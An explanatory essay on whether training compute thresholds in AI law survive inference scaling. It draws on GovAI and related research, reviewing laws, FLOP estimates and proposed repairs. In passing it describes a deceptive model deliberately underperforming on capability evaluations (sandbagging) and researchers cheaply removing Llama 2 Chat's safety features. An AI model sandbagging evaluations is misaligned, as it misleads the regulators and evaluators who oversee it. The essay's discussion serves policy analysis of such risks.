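# Do training compute thresholds survive inference scaling? The work of Lennart Heim and GovAI

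## Why regulators count computation, and where running a model fits in

A training compute threshold is an amount of computation written into law. A developer that uses more than this to train an AI model has extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union, California and New York have such thresholds, and bills before the US Congress would add a federal one. The reasoning is that models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.

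The thresholds don't count the computation a model uses after training, when it answers questions or carries out tasks. For years this hardly mattered, because models used so little computation on each answer. In autumn 2024, OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which do better on hard problems the longer they work on them. Lennart Heim and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had published the fullest defence of the thresholds a few months earlier.

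GovAI began in 2018 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and has been an independent non-profit since 2021. Both of the 2024 papers discussed below give Heim's affiliation as GovAI, but according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Heim also worked at RAND, an American research organisation, from January 2024 to December 2025. By mid-2026 Heim was an independent researcher in Washington, and GovAI's *Lennart Heim* page still lists an adjunct fellowship. The papers give their authors' views, and GovAI as an organisation takes no position in them.

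### Operations, and operations per second

Compute means computing power as a resource, and it is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations it takes to train a model. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. In their example, an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). At the rated speed, a developer would need about 10,000 of these chips for a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the usual threshold in American law. Chips in real training runs fall well short of their rated speed, and at 30 per cent of it the developer would need about 34,000.

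People confuse the total number of operations with the number per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, describes the "FLOPs" of a training threshold as "floating-point operations per second", although the threshold is a total. The difference matters legally because Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used both units. It set one threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model and another of 10^20 operations per second for possessing a computing cluster.

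A language model first learns to predict text in pre-training, the stage that has traditionally used the most computation. Post-training then improves the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts at a task.

Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the finished model. It is small for a single task but can match training compute in total. By a common rule of thumb, a language model uses six operations in training, and two when running, for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14, one thirty-billionth as much. But a service with a few hundred million users can write thirty billion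 answers within weeks, and by then it has used as much compute for inference as for training.

### Why compute and not something else

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for governing AI through its hardware. Its nineteen authors come from OpenAI, GovAI, several universities and other institutes. Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and the paper argues that compute is the easiest of these for governments to control. It also argues that compute is important enough to justify the effort, because the amount used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in thirteen years. The paper bases its claim that governments can control compute on four properties.

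Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs large buildings. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, of the kind Amazon had announced, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. An owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding one does not reveal which models run there.

Computing power is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

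Quantifiability is simpler still. Chips have published speeds, and inspectors can count them, whereas no one has a good measure of research talent.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain, which means a government that wants to track the hardware has few companies to deal with. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips.

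A training compute threshold relies mostly on compute being quantifiable. Sastry and colleagues explain in a footnote that a regulator can decide whether a rule applies to a model from the number of operations used to train it, without controlling any chips. The other properties matter when the regulator wants to check what the developer reports.

The paper argues that governments can use compute to strengthen three capacities. Visibility means knowing who is building and using advanced AI. One way to get it is an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers record every transfer of an AI chip. Allocation means influencing who gets to build what. The paper describes a "compute reserve", a public body that would buy most of the leading chips at market price and then sell or lease them at a pace it judged safe. Enforcement means making sure rules are followed. One example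 is a chip that communicates at full speed only with a pre-authorised group of other chips, so that no one could assemble a cluster big enough for a frontier training run.

The paper explores twelve such mechanisms without proposing them as a programme, and its authors "vary significantly in their views" on which of them, if any, would be desirable. They call the hardware-based enforcement ideas highly speculative. They also warn that the compute reserve could waste public money as its chips age and give its operators a power that societies rarely grant.

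They do endorse a more modest approach, in which governments leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, protect privacy, and keep compute controls for harms so large that punishment afterwards would come too late. Governments should also review the controls, including thresholds, at least once a year and add legal safeguards. Leaving small-scale computing alone depends on frontier training being too expensive for ordinary users, as it was in early 2024. They estimated that 10^26 operations from a cloud provider would cost at least $100 million. That figure is, if anything, too low, because the chip speed and hourly rate they list give about $100 million for the 2 × 10^25 FLOP they attribute to OpenAI's GPT-4, and about $500 million for 10^26.

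### Where inference comes in

Running models already took up most AI computation when the paper appeared. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's estimate that inference took 60 per cent of the energy used for its machine-learning work in 2019 to 2021, and estimates of 80 to 90 per cent from Nvidia and 90 per cent from Amazon's cloud business. These figures are old, come from the companies themselves and do not all measure the same thing, but inference has the larger share in each. Sastry and colleagues expected that share to rise as more consumers used AI.

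Although training is the smaller part of the computation, the authors think it needs regulating because rules on deployment alone would fail against the worst risks. They expect deployment rules as well. Once a model exists, a single copy runs on relatively little hardware, so it is very hard to find every place where someone is running it. Developers may publish the model's weights (the parameters that make it up), and criminals or foreign states may steal them. The harm also need not be proportional to how much the model is used. A model that designs a new pathogen has to do so only once, and it might do it inside the company that built it, before any customer has access.

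The argument about copies is strongest when a copy on modest hardware is nearly as dangerous as the original on a large cluster. It is weaker when a model needs a lot of inference compute per task to be most dangerous, because a thief would also need the chips to run it.

The authors knew that more inference compute could improve performance. In another footnote, they observe that one can run many copies of a language model in parallel and choose among their answers, and that such techniques can let a smaller model match a larger one. They do not take this into account when they discuss thresholds. Giving it so little weight was reasonable in February 2024, but looks less so now.

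Several of the mechanisms they explore do apply to deployment. Regulators might tell training from inference without reading anyone's data, because a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic while a training cluster mostly reads files stored on site. Cloud companies might ask for audit results before a large deployment, or shut a model down after an incident. Under "multiparty control", the riskiest training runs and inference jobs would start only after several parties had each signed with a cryptographic key. Governments could also subsidise inference for defensive purposes such as cybersecurity.

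All of this works for large deployments but poorly for small ones. Total inference compute may be many times training compute, but one user can do a lot of harm or good with a small fraction of it. The paper also describes the link between deployment compute and impact as looser than the link between training compute and capability, since some uses of a model carry far more risk than others.

They also concede limits unrelated to inference. Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of a given capability every year, and training spread over many sites may one day make large clusters unnecessary. They reply that the most capable models of the day will still come from the few developers who can spend the most, as long as scaling keeps improving models. Specialised models are a harder case. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23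 operations to train. Cheap changes after training can also undo expensive precautions. With $200 and one chip, researchers stripped the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. The authors say governments will need other tools for models and modifications on this scale.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Training threshold | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
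| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None for the presumption of systemic risk | In force; duties for these models began in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Revenue | Enacted |
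| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Not law; a revised version exists |

The European threshold is the lowest by a factor of ten. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Heim and Koessler think using a threshold this way, as a first filter, is broadly right.

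Executive Order 14110 required less. Companies had to report large training runs, the results of safety tests, and how they protected the model's weights. No publicly known model had reached the order's threshold of 10^26 operations when Sastry and colleagues wrote. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but its threshold is still in use. The high training thresholds in American bills are modeled on the order, as CSIS points out, and legislators often add a test of cost or revenue. California and New York use largely the same definition of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

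Congress has not passed a law regulating frontier AI. An autumn 2025 bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and any new definition would have needed a joint resolution of Congress. In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its lower tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The upper tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

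The July text would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but never lower it. This is an odd choice, because the official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances reduce the number of operations needed for a model of a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

Trahan has since proposed a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count it among three serious proposals as of 4 December, with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE draft comes closest to governing compute directly. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, set limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", of which compute is the obvious one to choose.

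The laws and bills also differ in which computation they count. The July FRONTIER Act text includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. A recital in the EU's law, which is an explanatory passage in the preamble, also includes the generation of synthetic data, which means running one model to write training material for another. The European count therefore already includes some inference done before deployment, but not the computation used to serve users afterward.

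## Heim and Koessler's case for training compute as a first filter

When the EU and the US adopted training compute thresholds, few researchers had written about them. Heim and Koessler tried to fill that gap with *Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2024 version). They conclude that training compute works well for choosing which models a regulator should examine, but not for deciding which safeguards those models need.

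### Six useful features

The most important feature they claim for training compute, and the most disputed, is that it tracks risk. The other five features are practical.

Training compute is a single number that is easy to measure and stays meaningful longer than a benchmark score, since a benchmark may soon become too easy for new models.

A training compute threshold is also hard to circumvent. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. A test score is easier to manipulate, because a developer could make a model do badly on one test without removing the ability it measures. Better algorithms do reduce the compute that a given ability requires, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion.

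Developers know early how much compute a training run will use, because a leading run can need tens of thousands of chips and companies plan it carefully. A law can therefore require strong security before training starts. Outsiders can check the figure too, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

Finally, training compute tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler put 10^25 operations at about $7 million and 10^26 at about $70 million, using what they call an optimistic rental price for chips. The compute that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies.

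### From compute to risk

The claim that compute tracks risk depends on three links. First, researchers have found scaling laws, by which training a model with more compute predictably lowers its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text or other data. Second, models with a lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. Third, more capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for worse purposes and rely on them more, and because they are more dangerous if they have the wrong goals.

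All of these links are loose. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although performance sometimes recovered in even larger models. Other abilities appeared suddenly as models grew, or only seemed to because the test gave no credit for nearly correct answers. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to use it for harm, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

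### A filter, then a closer look

Because of this weakness, Heim and Koessler want a crude measure to trigger only duties that are fairly cheap and that a regulator can lift again. Expensive or lasting duties need a better measure. Crossing the threshold should alert the regulator to the model and require the company to determine how dangerous it is through capability evaluations and a risk assessment. Most of the safeguards then depend on the results. A company might have to protect the model's weights from the start as a precaution, but it could relax that protection if the model turned out to be harmless.

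Heim and Koessler call training compute an initial filter, and point out that regulators already use such filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler think most rules for AI shouldn't depend on compute at all. Hiring software can discriminate, and models can infringe copyright, whatever their size.

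European law mostly follows this design. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make this difficult. The provider must supply the evidence, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it can't rely on safeguards it has added to the model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

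### Why not measure something better?

Several other measures track risk more closely than training compute does. Heim and Koessler rate eleven measures in what they call a first-pass ranking, based on their own judgement. The table shows their ratings for training compute and its main alternatives.

| Measure | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training? |
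|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

A risk estimate is the most direct measure because it covers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. But there is little history of general-purpose AI to learn from, so experts would have to imagine how it could go wrong, and they might miss important possibilities.

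Capability evaluations are difficult because a small change in the wording of a question can change the result, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. A company might also make its model underperform on purpose, or a deceptive model might do so itself, which researchers call sandbagging.

Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed for some level of performance, then 10^25 operations with that method count as 2 × 10^25 with the old one. Researchers disagree about which measure of performance to use, and a regulator might need to see a company's trade secrets to check its calculation. Heim and Koessler think the idea is promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

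The number of users matters for accidents and for some kinds of misuse. But it helps little in judging the risk from a model that someone steals before release, and nobody knows the number until the model is in use.

Training compute is therefore the only one of the five that is both easy to measure and known before training. The practical alternative is to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would ruin many start-ups and that most of the models tested would pose no such danger.

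### Hooker's objection

A month before the August version appeared, Sara Hooker called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time, Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes much the same case to policymakers.

Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Cleaner data and better training methods have allowed small models to beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Training compute also doesn't measure gains from techniques that improve a model while it runs. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number.

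In their direct reply, Heim and Koessler say that the essay "lacks nuance" about the features of training compute and the purpose of the thresholds, and that it describes the laws inaccurately. The rest of their paper answers the essay better. They accept that compute is a crude guide to risk, and cite Hooker on this point, but a filter can tolerate many errors as long as it catches the models most likely to be dangerous.

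The comparisons between small and large models don't weaken this argument much. Hooker compares them by their number of parameters, but training compute also depends on how much data a model learns from. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Another model with 3.8 billion parameters took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it learned from about a tenth as much text. Hooker's examples also include only models below the European threshold, so none of them shows an unregulated model overtaking a regulated one.

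Hooker's criticism of the numbers is stronger. Heim and Koessler admit that nobody knows how risky a model trained with a given amount of compute will be, and that it isn't obvious which way the threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but they also let more small developers train capable models, which is a reason to raise it. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. Heim and Koessler discuss a similar threshold, which stays at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model.

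A fixed threshold will catch more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports the initial filter, but its median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. By then the filter would no longer pick out only a handful of models. The European Commission planned to review its threshold in 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

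### Counting only pre-training

Heim and Koessler say their method would stop working if scaling laws ceased to hold, researchers moved away from deep learning, or pre-training became less important to what the finished model can do. They expected any such change to be gradual. Just over five weeks later, OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, whose score on a hard mathematics test rose with the amount of reinforcement learning it received after pre-training.

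This is awkward for their advice that regulators count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, so a threshold based on total training compute has no empirical basis. Fine-tuning also usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. The largest addition they knew of was 14 per cent, apart from a small robotics model at 200 per cent. Recounting would also be impractical, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, and each version might need a new report and new tests.

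Heim and Koessler knew that post-training could improve a model's capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They proposed allowing for this when setting the threshold. A regulator would look at what finished products can do, and might then lower the threshold by a factor of ten or so in case post-training improved.

The EU counts training compute differently. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used for generating synthetic data, fine-tuning, and other methods that improve a model before deployment. According to the European Commission, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. The developer can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a separate reward model that scores the main model's answers. The Commission allows the estimate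 to be off by up to 30 per cent.

The guidelines also deal with most of the practical objection. A developer adds up each model's training compute from the start of pre-training, so a new version doesn't restart the count. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) presents them as current guidance.

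### When a model's answers become training data

Fine-tuning took little compute because it used relatively few examples. Developers now also use compute to run a model that produces material for further training. Toby Ord calls this inference-during-training in his GovAI technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). A developer might ask a reasoning model for many proofs or computer programs, check which ones work, and train the next model on the best of them. OpenAI may have used o1 in this way to train its successor, o3. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of inference, because a model has to produce many attempts before the developer can reward the good ones.

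AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, shows how far this can go. It began as a network with random settings that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. For each move, a search algorithm ran the network thousands of times, which made the program play much better than the network alone. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated. After 72 hours of training, the program won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network played at a professional level even without the search.

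AlphaGo Zero had no pre-training in the usual sense, so a strict count of its pre-training compute would be zero. Heim and Koessler also describe pre-training as "the large training run", which would include AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. But under that description, their advice is unclear for a model with two large training runs.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, seems to be such a model. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and post-training took roughly 10^26 FLOP. Less than a year earlier, Heim and Koessler had given 14 per cent as the largest case among sizeable models, so the apparent rise to about 100 per cent is hard to call gradual.

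Whether a law applies can depend on which training compute is counted. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for post-training. The model is below the American threshold of 10^26 if only pre-training counts, but above it, at 1.2 × 10^26, if post-training counts too. It is over the European threshold either way, but a model trained with a tenth of the compute would be over or under that threshold depending on the count. The permitted error of 30 per cent adds to the uncertainty, since a developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.3 × 10^24 in good faith.

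Missing half of the compute is a fairly small error in itself, equal to about six months of growth when Heim and Koessler wrote. The incentive to avoid the threshold is a bigger problem. If only pre-training counts, a developer can move compute into reinforcement learning and stay under the threshold without necessarily building a weaker model. A developer that used ten times as much compute for post-training as for pre-training would have to count only an eleventh of the total. Training compute would then lose one of its main advantages, that it is hard to circumvent.

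An operation of reinforcement learning may add less capability than an operation of pre-training. Ord notes that Grok 4 doesn't seem to have improved much despite all the compute xAI used, and suggests that reinforcement learning may be extremely inefficient. A total that counts both equally would then make some models look more capable than they are. For an initial filter, overestimating capability is better than underestimating it, because an unnecessary evaluation does far less harm than a dangerous model that nobody examines. The EU's approach of counting everything is therefore sounder. Transformer also suggested counting reinforcement learning after o1 appeared.

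The European count can still leave out the compute used to train an earlier model. Ord discusses whether developers could repeat AlphaGo Zero's cycle with language models, though no lab was known to have done so successfully by October 2025. If each new model continued from the weights of the last, the developer would have to add up the compute for all of them. If the developer instead trained a fresh model on the old one's answers, it would count the compute used to generate those answers but not the compute used to train the old model.

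### What the EU learns before release

Ord also warns that a company could use inference-during-training to make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. The compute would count towards the European threshold, but Ord says the threshold requires oversight only when the company places the model on the EU market.

The European Commission's guidance is stricter than this. A provider should estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins, and if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, starting with that run. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent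 of global turnover or €15 million.

Ord is right about models that a company never intends to sell in Europe, because the duties fall on providers that place a model on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before then. Early notification also gives the Commission limited information. The provider must report its compute estimate and method, but it needs to describe the model's expected abilities only if it wants to contest the classification.

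A model used only inside the company can still fall under the rules. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only writes training data for its successor might qualify if the company sells the successor in Europe and couldn't have built it otherwise. The Commission's guidelines don't mention this case and leave such questions to individual assessment.

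## How extra computation per answer weakens the threshold, and proposed repairs

Ord calls the extra compute that a model uses on its users' requests inference-at-deployment, and no threshold in force counts it.

There are two main ways to use extra computation per answer. A model can write a longer chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before its answer, and use the extra steps to catch mistakes or try another approach. Or a user can run the model on the same problem many times and pick one result, for instance by taking the most common answer or testing each program it writes. Neither method changes the model's weights, so its training compute stays the same.

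OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 how much extra computation per answer could improve a model's results. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on that year's AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 per cent, and using a trained scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent. GPT-4o, an earlier model without o1's reinforcement learning, improved only from 9 to 13 per cent with 64 attempts. Most of o1's lead therefore came from learning to reason at length, and repeated attempts added less.

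On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 64 attempts raised o1's score by less than one percentage point. Repeated attempts help most when there is a way to check the answers. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, because the contest's scoring identified the programs that worked.

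Newer models can use far more inference compute, especially as agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens such agents could use per task. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. About 8 per cent of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

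### What ten times more inference is worth

Ord converts inference compute into training compute with a rule of thumb that the research group Epoch AI published in 2023. Under this rule, ten times more inference compute on a task improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute, until the gains level off. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats the 2023 work's warning that techniques and fields vary too much for precise numbers.

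If C is a model's training compute and k is the number of tenfold increases in inference compute per task, the rule is:

equivalent training compute = C × r^k, with r between 3 and 10

Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and given 10,000 times more inference compute per task. This is four tenfold increases, so k = 4. The table also shows the result for a hundredfold increase.

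| Value of r | 100 times more inference | 10,000 times more inference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |

The essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord's first version of the argument, counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute. That makes r about 5 and gives 6 × 10^26, which rounds to Ord's answer of 10^27. With 10,000 times more inference, the model performs like one above the European threshold for any r in the range. At r = 3, its equivalent training compute is still slightly below the American threshold of 10^26.

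The formula doesn't account for the limit on gains from inference. Ord says these gains often level off after a few tenfold increases in inference compute, so the example may already go too far. As evidence that the limit is moving, Ord cites a set of visual puzzles on which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini. But o3 is also a newer and better model, so the comparison doesn't show how much o1-mini would improve with 10,000 times more inference.

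A model's training also limits how much it can gain from extra inference. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, gave Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, up to 256 attempts at each problem. It still did worse than a version of Llama 70B trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They call this limit a "reasoning floor", though it is a ceiling for the ordinary model. A trained scoring function of the kind OpenAI used with o1 might have raised the limit, but they did not use one.

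Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's example more directly in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, comparing public benchmark results for models with different amounts of training compute. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, one group of models needed about 111,000 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two numbers differ by a factor of only 14. The smaller factor puts r at about 7 instead of 5, which means inference was a better substitute for training than the study concludes. Both values are within Ord's range.

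The study also supports the objection about plateaus. Scores levelled off in every period it covers, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. Some of the levelling off may come from the tests, since no model can score above 100 per cent. The number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown.

Differences between tasks are large too. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, which took a ninth as much compute to train. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller one gained more. So r varies, and it falls towards 1 as a model approaches its plateau.

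Ord's calculation is therefore an illustration, and a model that gains this much on one task may gain little on most others. But Ord notes that someone seeking a chemical or biological weapon may need high performance on only a few tasks, and could afford a lot of inference on each. Hacking, another possible misuse, is one of the fields where AISI found large gains.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a test

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives a similar figure of 3.5 × 10^24 for R1 and says R1 matched o1's reported performance.

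Caparelli Piochi concludes that training compute no longer reliably predicts what a deployed model can do. R1 shows that a model below the threshold could match a leading one, but it is weaker evidence about inference scaling. Both R1 and o1 reason at length before they answer, so unless R1 used much more inference per question, something else must explain how it matched o1 with less training compute. It is also unclear whether R1 did use less, because OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute.

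Better algorithms are a likely explanation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a paper that Heim co-wrote for the Institute for Law and AI, cites research finding that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. At that pace, its 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute would be equivalent to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 came out, close to the 2 × 10^25 that Sastry and colleagues attribute to GPT-4.

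Ruiloba Portilla also cites an estimate that on some mathematics and science tests, reasoning models do as well as ordinary models with ten times their training compute. Matching R1 on such tests with GPT-4's methods would take about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which is above even the American threshold. Roughly half of the gain, in orders of magnitude, would come from reasoning and the rest from better algorithms. This rough estimate suggests that R1 would have been a problem for a fixed threshold even without inference scaling.

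Like R1, gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with training compute estimated at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither is among the strongest models of 2026. Developers of most closed models don't disclose their training compute, so a leading model could be below 10^26 FLOP without outsiders knowing. One below 10^25 FLOP would be surprising, because xAI reportedly used about 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4's post-training alone.

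### Ord's two versions

Ord became more cautious about the consequences during 2025. In his February essay, he wrote that rapid growth in inference-at-deployment would "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds", and that the model with 10^24 FLOP in his example "threatens to break this entire approach". In the October version, which GovAI published, he wrote that inference scaling would "potentially undermine" such measures, and that the same example "complicates" the use of a threshold.

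The October version also says that a weaker link between training compute and capability doesn't necessarily mean giving up thresholds. Models above the threshold benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. The gains from extra inference also plateau, which limits how far a smaller model can catch up.

Ruiloba Portilla's results support both points. But those points justify using the threshold to find the most capable models, and a regulator also wants to find every model dangerous enough to need safeguards. A model below the threshold that can help someone build a weapon needs them even if a larger model could help more. The threshold is still useful for finding new dangers, which will probably appear first in the largest models, but it becomes less reliable at catching smaller models that reach the same level later.

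### Adding inference to the count

One possible repair is to apply the threshold to the sum of training and inference compute. But total inference compute would be a poor measure because it depends mostly on how popular a model is, so a harmless chatbot with enough users would eventually cross any threshold.

The amount of inference compute used per task tracks capability more closely, but it depends on the user. In his February essay, Ord objects that including inference in a threshold would shift regulation from dangerous objects to dangerous uses of them. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and its developer couldn't know before training whether the rules would apply.

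Heim's paper with the Institute for Law and AI says developers could move some of their compute from training to inference and get an equally capable system with less training compute. It suggests that regulators could consider the compute for a single inference alongside training compute to get a more accurate picture of a model. But it warns that this may be impractical, because developers rarely publish the necessary data and researchers know less about how inference compute affects capability than they do about training compute. New techniques can also make inference more efficient.

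Osogami (2025) adds in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that it is often unclear where one run of a model ends. An agent can save its results for another agent to use, and several people can run the same agent on one problem without knowing about each other. Some agents may also keep learning while they work, so that training and inference can't be separated. Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent may take without human involvement. That might be a sensible rule for using agents, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide which models to examine before release.

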